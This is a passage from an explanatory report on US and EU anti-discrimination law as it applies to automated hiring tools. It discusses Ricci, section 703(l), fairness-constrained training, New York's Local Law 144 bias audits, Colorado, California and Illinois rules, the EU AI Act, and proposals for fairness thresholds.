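Disparate-impact law seems to encourage this choice, because an employer can lose a case by refusing a less discriminatory alternative. The closest precedent is *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999). The New York county's earlier police entrance exams had disadvantaged minority candidates. In 1994 the county gave more than 25,000 people a new 25-part exam. Its advisers then decided to count only nine parts, a combination that narrowed the racial gap and still predicted performance. Unsuccessful candidates sued, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals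 court for New York, ruled for the county. The county had scored everyone on the same nine parts, and the court held that wanting to avoid the earlier disparity was not the same as intending to discriminate against other candidates.

Ten years later, the Supreme Court made the timing of such decisions much more important in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, had tested 118 firefighters for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant's exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58 per cent), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32 per cent) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20 per cent). The city had 15 vacancies in the two ranks, and under its rules no Black candidate scored high enough for any of them. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim.

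Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Court ruled for them by five votes to four. It held that the city had engaged in disparate treatment by discarding the results because of the race of the people who did well. The city could have justified this only with a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. Impact ratios of 0.54 and 0.34 were far below four-fifths, but the Court did not think they were enough, because the exams were job-related and the city had not shown that an equally valid alternative was available.

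*Ricci* creates a problem for any standard that relies on a threshold alone. An employer that threw out a tool's results whenever a ratio fell below 0.8 would sometimes commit disparate treatment to avoid a disparate-impact claim it would have defeated.

The majority in *Ricci* wrote that an employer may consider, "before administering a test or practice, how to design that test or practice" to give everyone a fair opportunity. It did not adopt the view, which some lawyers argue for, that any step taken to avoid a disparate impact is disparate treatment because the employer acts on account of race or sex. The New Haven candidates had studied for months under announced rules, and the city changed the outcome after it knew who had won. Nobody has a comparable claim to the results of a model the employer has not yet used.

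This distinction permits a developer to compare its ten models on last year's applications and install one before the next vacancy opens. If an employer switches models while filling a vacancy because too few Black applicants passed, its position looks much closer to New Haven's, though it may still replace the model for later vacancies. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo* (2013), the Second Circuit let a city adopt a new police exam even though a white captain lost the benefit of his result on the old one. The distinction is harder to apply to a tool that its maker retrains every week, because each batch of results is also evidence used to design the next version.

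The ADEA allows an employer to choose a model because it helps older applicants, but choosing one because it favours younger applicants would be ordinary disparate treatment. Under *Cline*, younger workers have no claim under the Act when an employer favours older workers.

### Training with a fairness constraint

Instead of training ten models and hoping that one has a small gap, a developer can build the aim into the training. A model normally learns by minimising its prediction error, $L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's settings. The developer can add a penalty for the difference in selection rates:

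$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \lambda \left| P_\theta(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{women}) - P_\theta(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{men}) \right|.$$

A larger $\lambda$ narrows the gap further but makes the model less accurate. The training program uses each past applicant's sex to calculate the penalty, but the finished model doesn't take sex as an input, so it gives the same score to a man and a woman with identical CVs.

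No US appeals court appears to have decided whether this is lawful. The developer's best argument is that it resembles *Hayden*, where the county also looked at racial results while deciding how to score an exam and then scored everyone alike. An opponent could reply that the county chose among parts of an exam, whereas the penalty adjusts every weight in the model to reduce the gap. The difference seems to be one of degree, because a developer who tried a million models and chose the one with the smallest gap would get much the same result.

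The method can also treat individuals oddly. Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley showed in 2018 that a model that cannot use sex as an input may close the gap by rewarding traits correlated with it. In their simulated hiring data, the model favoured long hair, which helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women. They found that separate cut-offs for men and women would have closed the gap with less loss of accuracy, but this is the remedy the law most clearly forbids.

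Another possible defence is that the constraint is a form of voluntary affirmative action. The Supreme Court has allowed some employers to consider race or sex to correct a clear imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs, if the plan is temporary and does not unnecessarily harm others. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a California county promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, although she scored 73 in an interview and he scored 75. No woman had ever held one of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs. The Court upheld the promotion because sex was one factor among several and both candidates were qualified. The legal scholar Jason Bent argued in 2020 that the same reasoning could allow developers to consider race when training a model.

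That defence has become riskier. The EEOC rescinded its affirmative action guidelines, effective 6 July 2026. According to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, employers can no longer defend actions taken after that date by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith. Only the Supreme Court can overrule *Johnson*, but the present Court might well do so, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

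### Different cut-offs and section 703(l)

In the 1980s many state employment offices gave job seekers an aptitude test and reported each result as a percentile within the person's own racial group. A Black applicant and a white applicant with the same number of correct answers could receive different scores. Congress ended this practice, known as race norming, when it amended Title VII in 1991. Section 703(l) forbids employers "to adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter" the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

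Section 703(l) contains no defence of business necessity and no exception for good intentions. An employer that sets the cut-off at 70 for men and 67 for women breaks the law even if the score underrates women by exactly three points and the adjustment makes the tool more accurate. A calibration standard might require that same adjustment. The majority in *Ricci* also relied on the section, reasoning that if an employer may not rescore a test by race, it can hardly discard the test altogether to get a better racial result.

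The ban clearly covers some correction methods that computer scientists use. Reject option classification, which accepts borderline women and rejects borderline men, in effect gives the two sexes different cut-offs. FairHOME, which takes a majority decision over altered copies of each person's data, is a harder case. It changes some results, but two people who differ only in their protected attributes always get the same answer, so it is difficult to say which of them the method has treated worse.

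An employer may still lower the cut-off for everyone. It may also treat similar scores as ties, a practice called banding. The Seventh Circuit distinguished banding from race norming in *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001). A band from 67 to 72 would put more women in contention without changing anybody's score because of sex. The court said that banding would be unlawful if the employer adopted it to make Black candidates' lower scores look higher.

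Physical tests are a partial exception for sex. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14. Jay Bauer did 29 and lost his chance to become an agent. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), the Fourth Circuit held that such standards can be lawful if they reflect physiological differences and demand the same level of fitness from both sexes. That reasoning depends on physical differences, so it would not help the maker of a CV-screening tool.

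The law is unsettled on whether a CV score is an "employment related test". Congress had aptitude exams in mind, and a developer could argue that sorting applications is not testing. That argument is unlikely to help much, because a lower cut-off for women is also disparate treatment under the main provisions of Title VII.

**Age.** Section 703(l) does not name age, and the ADEA has no similar section. Under the EEOC's regulations, preferring an older person to a younger one because of age does not violate the ADEA, even if the younger person is over 40. An employer may therefore set the cut-off score at 70 for people under 40 and 67 for everyone else, or give extra points to people over 60. It cannot give extra points to people in their forties and withhold them from people in their sixties. In states that protect younger adults from age discrimination, it might not be allowed to give extra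 points for age.

Correcting for age can create a gap that the employer may not correct in the same way. In the earlier example of a tool whose older applicants were mostly men, correcting for age lowered the impact ratio for women from 0.98 to 0.75. The employer may lawfully set a lower cut-off for older applicants, which could have the same effect, but it cannot respond with a lower cut-off for women. It also cannot give extra points to older women or older Black women. Those adjustments would depend on sex or race as well as age, so the employer has to find a better model instead.

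### The change in federal policy

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped relying on the theory in their own enforcement. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel argued for the policy on constitutional grounds, in the same opinion that set out a lenient reading of business necessity.

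The argument starts from the rule that the federal government may not discriminate by race or make others do so. Almost every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group, the opinion reasons, so employers who fear liability will watch their racial results and adjust their decisions to improve them. The opinion treats New Haven as an example. It concludes that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way of detecting practices that are likely to conceal intentional discrimination, and it sets three limits meant to keep it to that role:

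- The employer needs only a rational business reason for the practice.
- The person suing must identify the particular practice and prove that it caused the disparity.
- The person suing must also prove that an alternative would cause a smaller disparity and serve the employer equally well, with cost and other burdens taken into account.

If the cost or effectiveness of the alternative is open to reasonable debate, the employer wins.

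Software might meet the last requirement more often than older hiring methods do, because an expert with access to the training data could produce a second model that is as accurate as the first and costs no more to run, but has a smaller gap. But the opinion holds that neutral actions "motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance" are intentional discrimination against the group they disadvantage. An employer could therefore be liable for disparate impact if it refused the second model, or be accused of disparate treatment if it adopted that model to narrow the racial gap. The opinion doesn't explain how an employer should avoid both risks.

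The opinion also does not discuss section 703(l), which weakens its claim that the statute compels racial preferences. In that section, Congress had already forbidden the simplest way to improve a racial result, adjusting the scores. New Haven's decision shows that the pressure the opinion describes is real, but *Ricci* gave the firefighters a remedy without narrowing disparate-impact law for everyone else.

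A group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July, which Husch Blackwell summarised. They wrote that Title VII has always covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the employer's motive. They objected that the opinion relies on Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and ignores the majority's way of reconciling the two prohibitions. They also said the opinion offers no evidence that the law pushes employers to make decisions based on race.

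The objection about Scalia is fair, but the opinion also cites *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case in which a majority of the Court warned that disparate-impact liability without safeguards could lead to racial quotas. In *Ricci* the majority expressly left the constitutional question open. Scalia predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection", and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, considers the question ready for today's very different Court.

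The former officials were especially concerned about AI, since employers might read the opinion as permission to use screening tools that nobody has validated. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argued that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. The opinion presumes that selection tests are job-related, so an employer would seldom have to show this with data.

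### What the opinion leaves in force

The opinion does not amend Title VII or bind the courts. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding only the EEOC, which requested it. Rejected applicants can still sue, as can state agencies under state law. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* adds that some states have recently strengthened disparate-impact claims. A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government tells clients that courts are unlikely to hear disputes about today's decisions before President Trump's term ends, so an employer that buys a tool now may have to defend it under a different administration.

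The Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, are closer to being rescinded. The opinion called them unconstitutional, partly because of what they require of validation studies, including 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that correlates scores with job performance. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the EEOC had sent its plan to rescind them to the White House for review. The agency's agenda had forecast a final rule in November, effective in January 2027, but none had appeared by early December.

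Other agencies have moved faster. HR Daily Advisor reported that the Labor Department repealed its rules for federal contractors, which had included the Guidelines, effective 26 October. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations.

Even the EEOC's rescission of the Guidelines would leave the claim and the employer's defence in place, because, as Ogletree Deakins points out, both are in Title VII itself. The EEOC acknowledges that Title VII lets it make binding rules only on procedure, records and reporting, so the Guidelines have always been advice on how to read the statute. Employers would lose an accepted method of proving the defence, but courts may keep using that method because they have relied on it for decades.

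The Office of Legal Counsel says in a footnote that it does not address the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. It notes that age is not a "suspect class", the term for a trait that makes judges especially distrustful of a law that uses it. The Supreme Court held this in *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), when it let Massachusetts retire its state police officers at 50. The Constitution lets governments classify people by age for any rational reason, so a law that encourages employers to track their results by age raises no comparable constitutional problem.

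When a government classifies people by sex, courts require a strong justification, stronger than for age but weaker than for race. The opinion's constitutional argument is mostly about race, but its three limits would also apply to sex, since Title VII protects both in the same words. If Congress required every employer to meet one numerical threshold for all three attributes, the law would be hardest to defend under the Constitution for race and easier to defend for sex, and it would face almost no constitutional challenge over age.

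Unlike the opinion, the executive order covers every kind of disparate impact, so older applicants are unlikely to get much help from federal agencies either. They would have to bring their own cases, where courts allow it.

### Positive action in Europe

EU law lets member states take positive action, meaning measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected attribute. The Court of Justice has set the limits mainly in cases about sex. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule in Bremen, Germany, that automatically preferred a woman to an equally qualified man wherever women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule from North Rhine-Westphalia because the employer still had to consider each man individually and could appoint him if reasons specific to him outweighed the preference for the woman. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish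 rule that preferred a sufficiently qualified woman even to a better-qualified man.

A tool that automatically gave women a cut-off of 67 and men one of 70 would probably fail, both because it would prefer some women to men with higher scores and because nobody would consider the men individually. A tool that flagged ties for a recruiter to resolve, with a preference for the under-represented sex, would be much closer to *Marschall*, provided national law allowed it.

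Developers have more freedom to use age. Directive 2000/78 also permits positive action for age, and its Article 6 exception expressly mentions special conditions to help both young people and older workers into employment. But unlike the ADEA, the directive also protects the young, so a lower cut-off for people over 50 would need a legitimate aim and proportionate means.

### Race data and the AI Act

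A European developer may find it harder to measure a racial gap than to correct one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, treats racial and ethnic origin as special category data, which organisations may not process unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but a job applicant may not feel free to refuse. Other exceptions depend on national law, which varies. Britain, whose data protection law derives from the GDPR, expressly allows the use of race data to monitor equality of opportunity. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may not be based on ethnic origin or race.

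Guessing race from surnames, as American regulators have done, does not easily avoid the ban. In *OT* (2022), a case about the published interests of Lithuanian officials, the Court of Justice held that the same protection covers data, such as the name of a person's partner, from which someone can deduce a sensitive trait.

Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act let providers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring tools, process special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. It also had to restrict access to the data, keep them from other organisations, record why it needed them, and delete them once it had corrected the bias.

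Amendments in 2026 moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, but kept the strict necessity test. They also postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk hiring tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The permission concerns only data protection, so an employer that lawfully collects race data to find a gap must still respect the limits on positive action when closing it.

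Sex and age are not special categories, so a developer does not have to meet the strict-necessity test to use them. It still needs a lawful basis, such as a legitimate interest in testing its product, and should collect no more data than it needs, but it can compare the four groups formed by sex and two age bands fairly easily. To compare all 28 subgroups formed by sex, seven racial categories and the same two age bands, it would also have to justify processing race data.

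## What do existing rules on automated decisions require to be tested?

New York City's rules for hiring tools specify which groups to compare and what formula to use. Colorado, California, Illinois and the European Union have also adopted rules on automated decisions, but none of these prescribes a formula, and none of the five jurisdictions sets a pass mark.

| Rule | Attributes named | Combinations tested | Metric | Pass mark | Consequence |
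|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Sex, race and ethnicity | Sex with race | Impact ratio | None | Employer publishes the result |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | None | None | None | None | No bias test, but ordinary discrimination claims remain |
| California, 2025 regulations | All in state employment law, including sex, race and age | None required, but state law protects combinations | None | None | Courts may weigh the testing as evidence |
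| Illinois, HB 3773 | All in state employment law, including sex, race and age | None | None | None | A discriminatory effect breaks the law |
| EU AI Act | Those in EU equality law | None | Provider chooses | Provider chooses | Provider must correct the bias it finds |

### How New York's audit works

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers in the city from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The city passed the law in 2021 and began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the audit method.

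For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates impact ratios separately for the two sexes, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. These are 23 of the 71 groups that can be formed from sex, race and two age bands, alone or in combination, and the other 48 all involve age.

The city's own worked example has 2,571 applicants. These are the lowest ratios in its three comparisons:

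| Comparison | Group with the lowest ratio | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | 555 of 1,181 | 0.979 |
| Race and ethnicity | Black applicants | 170 of 390 | 0.84 |
| Sex with race and ethnicity | Native American women | 7 of 17 | 0.789 |

Only the combined comparison produces a ratio below four-fifths, which is a good argument for requiring it. But if the tool had selected one more Native American woman, the ratio for Native American women would have been 0.90.

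Many tools give scores and leave the cut-off to the employer. The auditor of such a tool finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each category that scored above it. In the city's second example, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The ratio for women is 0.82, just above four-fifths. But only 25 per cent of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 per cent of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish that figure, but not to change the tool or stop using it.

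### Age and very small groups

The city took its categories from the EEOC's annual employer report, which omits age. A tool that rejected everyone over 50 could therefore score 1.00 on every ratio in its published audit. So could the hypothetical tool that passes every pairwise test but selects older Black women at half the rate of older Black men. According to research cited in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the list of categories is narrow partly because of industry lobbying.

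If the EEOC ends the annual report, as it proposed in July, the city's definition will refer to a form that employers no longer file. The city may then have to write its own list, and it could add age.

Adding age would also create more categories that each make up less than 2 per cent of the data, and auditors may leave out the impact ratios for categories that small. In the city's first example, three of the 14 combinations are below 2 per cent. One of them, Native American women, has the only ratio below 0.8, so an auditor could omit it. If half the people in each combination were 40 or over, splitting each combination into two age bands would put 10 of the resulting 28 subgroups below 2 per cent.

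A minimum number of people would also make more statistical sense than a percentage as the limit for leaving out a category. Four Native Hawaiian men make up 2.4 per cent of the applicants in the "culture fit" example, so the auditor has to calculate a ratio for them, even though one man's score could change it greatly. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a category with 1,900 people, more than twice the 855 needed to reliably detect a gap at the four-fifths line.

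### What the auditors learned

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) described building software for these audits at Eticas, a company that sells such audits. They suspected that some published audits used data from outside New York, because the mix of applicants didn't look like the city's population. The rule normally requires data from actual use of the tool, but it does not require the applicants to be New Yorkers or the data to be recent.

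They would limit audits to the past 12 months and to hiring relevant to the city. That would make the results easier to compare but would shrink the samples, and many subgroups are already too small. They would also abolish the 2 per cent provision. If applicants matched the city's population, the provision would let auditors omit the ratios for multiracial men and multiracial women, who make up 1.57 and 1.83 per cent of the population.

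Some of their criticism applies to any test of this kind. The tool is only one step in hiring, so its ratio does not show who got the job. Auditors also depend on data from the company they audit. The two authors suggest that regulators re-examine a small random share of systems in full, working with the developers to run each one.

Neither Local Law 144 nor the city's rule contains a threshold. The city says only that its calculations are consistent with the section of the federal Guidelines where the four-fifths rule appears. Yet people who conduct these audits for a living have written that the law relies on the "80/20 rule" but does not enforce it. If they can read a pass mark into the law, employers and applicants probably do too.

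### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116. In 53 per cent of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined.

An earlier study they cite looks more reassuring, because it found that 96 per cent of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because the earlier study counts individual ratios while the other counts whole audits. If each of an audit's 23 ratios had an independent 4 per cent chance of being low, about 61 per cent of audits would contain at least one low ratio. A standard that required every ratio to reach 0.8 would therefore fail many tools whose ratios were nearly all acceptable.

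Missing data makes the published ratios less certain. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues imagined that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If a tool selected $k$ of the $n$ known members of that group, and $x$ applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie in the range

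$$\frac{k}{n+x} \;\leq\; \text{selection rate} \;\leq\; \frac{k+x}{n+x}.$$

In the city's first example, the tool selected 75 of 164 Black women, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.876. The tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were Black women, the selection rate for Black women overall could be from 18 to 79 per cent, and their impact ratio against white men could be as low as 0.35.

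On this assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios in the audits that disclosed enough information could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this worst case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

Some audits could not have detected bias in the tool. Auditors may use artificial test data if there is too little real data, and 16 per cent of the audit reports did. In one of these, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, and in another, every group had the same selection rate. Auditors also calculated ratios differently. Just over half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, as the rule requires.

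Even a careful audit may not accurately describe the employer using it, because several employers can share one audit based on their pooled data. The pool may also cover different jobs. In the pymetrics records, pooled averages hid large gaps in particular positions. A rejected applicant who reads an employer's audit often cannot tell how much of the data came from that employer.

### The trouble with the median

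The city's first draft compared the average scores of groups. The final rule compares the share of each group above the median. With $S$ for the score, $m$ for the median of all applicants and $A$ for the group, the impact ratio for group $a$ is

$$\frac{P(S > m \mid A=a)}{\max_b P(S > m \mid A=b)}.$$

Comparing the shares of each group that score above the median treats every employer as if it accepted the top half of its applicants, and few do. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and one group averages 51 and the other 49. About 54 per cent of the first group and 46 per cent of the second score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, it picks 11.7 per cent of the first group and 8.3 per cent of the second, a ratio of about 0.7. The published ratio would be above four-fifths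 even though the ratio for the employer's actual selections is below it.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) showed in *Local Law 144* that the metric can miss a gap entirely. In one of their examples, two groups have the same average score of 50, but the standard deviation is 6 in one and 14 in the other. Exactly half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio is 1.00. With a cut-off of 60, however, the group with the smaller standard deviation passes at a fifth of the rate of the other.

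They then examined the scores of 77,460 real candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and used a cut-off of 50 out of 100. They checked each model for gaps by gender and by ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons. In four of these, whether the ratio was below 0.8 depended on whether they used the company's cut-off or the median. In three of the four, the ratio was below 0.8 at the company's cut-off but not at the median. The problem therefore occurs in practice, but it affected a minority of the comparisons in this company's data.

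Filippi and colleagues, who worked for the audit firm Holistic AI, proposed two replacements. One is the average of the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both detect differences that the median misses, but in their simplest form they give a cut-off that rejects almost nobody as much weight as the one the employer uses. An employer with a fixed cut-off could test only that one, which is also the practice a court would examine. The tool's maker can't do this in advance for every customer, so it would have to report ratios at several cut-offs.

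### Enforcement, and what an audit is worth in court

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and judged the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department responsible.

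The department accepted most of the recommendations. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and an early focus on areas including algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

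Stricter enforcement would produce more and better audits, but it would not by itself make any tool fairer. An employer can incur penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day for failing to meet the audit, publication or notice requirements, but there is no penalty for a low ratio. Many employers can also avoid the audit, because the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules other conclusions, including human ones. Gerchick and colleagues found audits from about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Outsiders cannot tell which of the other companies are breaking the law and which have decided that it does not apply to them.

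An employer that has had its tool audited can still be sued for discrimination, because Local Law 144 leaves applicants' right to sue intact. The city's Commission on Human Rights enforces the city's ban on discrimination, while a different department enforces the audit requirement. A favorable ratio might help the employer rebut a claim about sex or race if the data came from the job in question. Because the ratios are public, a rejected applicant's lawyer can also use an unfavorable one as evidence. The audit doesn't help either side in an age claim.

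### Colorado repeals its duty of care

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which meant unlawful treatment or impact on grounds that included sex, race and age. Businesses had to carry out impact assessments, but the Act did not prescribe a metric. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act, and the news site CFO Dive reported that the company considered the term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague. A numerical threshold would have answered that complaint, but legislators would have faced all the difficulties of choosing one.

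On 14 May 2026 the governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces the Colorado AI Act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new statute imposes no duty of care on algorithmic discrimination. It also drops the impact assessments and required risk-management programmes, as the privacy group EPIC pointed out.

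The remaining requirements mostly concern information. A developer must tell its customers what kinds of data it trained the system on and what limitations it knows of. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the system. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the part the system played. The rejected applicant can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. An older Black woman might learn from this why the tool rejected her, but not whether it rejects older Black women more often than other people.

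The statute requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on the explanations given after a rejection and on the rights to correction and human review. The attorney general may also clarify when a system "materially influences" a decision, which determines whether the statute applies. Rules on these subjects would not need to include a bias test.

Discrimination by software is still illegal after the repeal. The new statute expressly lets people sue developers and employers under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, and courts must divide the fault between the two. A contract that shifts a company's liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other party is generally void. Complying with the statute is no defence to a discrimination claim, so the maker of the CV-screening tool could supply every document Colorado requires and still have to pay its share of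 the damages.

### California and Illinois

California's Civil Rights Council extended the state's employment discrimination rules to automated systems from 1 October 2025. The rules apply the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, which covers sex, race and age together and is now part of the case against Workday. They do not require anyone to test a tool, but if an applicant sues, the court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how thorough and recent the testing was, the results and how the employer responded.

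Testing can therefore help an employer more in California than in New York or Colorado, though no result guarantees that the employer will win a case. An employer that found a gap and ignored it might be worse off than if it had not tested. Testing is becoming a more pressing issue, since PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported closer attention from state regulators in July.

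The regulations do not list combinations to test, but the Act has protected "any combination" of its listed characteristics since January 2025. An employer that had tested its tool only for sex, race and age separately would have weak evidence against a claim by an older Black woman. California sets no numerical standard, but it comes closest of the five to covering all three attributes and their combinations.

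Illinois amended its Human Rights Act through HB 3773. The amendment's two main provisions, in force since 1 January 2026, require notice of AI use and ban discriminatory use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An employer breaks the law if it uses AI that has the effect of discriminating on a protected ground in recruitment, hiring, promotion or several other decisions, even if it did not intend to discriminate. The amendment does not mention combined grounds, bias tests or thresholds, so testing a tool does not automatically protect an employer.

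HB 3773, an Illinois amendment, could help older outside applicants in Chicago, who cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. It refers to effects on "employees", and Dale Kleber's federal claim failed because of that word. But the amendment also mentions recruitment and hiring, which would make little sense if it excluded applicants.

The amendment also bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, which stops an employer from screening out applicants from a mostly Black neighbourhood. The ban seems not to cover an auditor who estimates applicants' race from their surnames and addresses, because the auditor does not use the estimate to choose anyone. But this is less clear, so a cautious employer may prefer to ask applicants their race directly.

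### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm health and safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used.

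The article does not list protected attributes, but it covers sex, race and age because it refers to discrimination under EU law. It is less clear whether it covers their combinations. After *Parris*, a provider could argue that it need only examine each ground separately. However, the article's reference to fundamental rights is broader, and a provider that never considered older Black women as a group would have trouble showing that it had examined the data properly.

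Article 10 is about data, and balanced data do not guarantee balanced decisions. A model trained on plenty of older Black women's CVs can still score them low, for instance because past recruiters did. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system itself against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance and suited to its purpose. The Act also requires technical documentation that includes the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. Every provider therefore needs a metric, but two makers of similar hiring tools could choose different ones, so a tool that passes its own maker's test might fail the other's.

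Technical standards could narrow that choice. In 2021, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 24027, a report on bias in AI systems that describes several metrics, including demographic parity and equalised odds. The report offers guidance rather than requirements, and it does not choose a metric or set an acceptable value. In 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were drafting standards on managing bias and on data set quality to support the Act.

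If the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the AI Act requirements that the standard covers. The presumption does not extend to the national laws that implement the equality directives, and a rejected job applicant would sue under those laws. The employer could offer the provider's test results as evidence that the tool treats groups alike, but it would still have to justify any particular disadvantage that the applicant showed.

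## What has been proposed in place of one threshold?

New York, Colorado, California, Illinois and the EU have declined to set a pass mark, yet many people who test software for discrimination want one. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how American lenders test their models for discrimination. Regulators expected lenders to test but had not told them which metric to use or how large a gap between groups would be acceptable. One engineer doubted they had ever seen two institutions test exactly the same way. Several interviewees wanted the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to set a numerical threshold.

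The wish for a fixed threshold is reasonable. With one, a software maker knows before the sale what the tool has to achieve. Checking it takes little more than a spreadsheet calculation, an employer can use it to compare two products, and an inspector can enforce it without hiring an expert. Without a threshold, one lender in the study searched widely for fairer models, while another often did not test ordinary credit models at all. A lawyer at the second lender thought it could defend those models as normal practice. A threshold would at least have made that lender test them.

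An employer can meet a threshold without treating anyone better. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.70. If the employer advertises to men who have no chance of passing, and 20 of them apply, the men's selection rate falls to 50 per cent and the ratio rises to 0.84. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two other tricks: adding or dropping protected attributes until the results look good, and trying many metrics but reporting only the favourable ones. A legislature could prevent the second by prescribing one metric. It would also have to prescribe the age bands, because different ways of grouping ages can produce very different results (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, *Fair Enough?*).

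A threshold can also reassure people too much. An employer whose tool scores 0.81 has no reason to look for a model that scores 0.95, even if one is easy to find. And if the law penalises 0.79 but not 0.80, an employer just below the line has a strong incentive to choose the last few people by race or sex. The Supreme Court's warning about quotas in *Inclusive Communities* applies most strongly when courts use a number to decide cases.

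### A common statistic for judges

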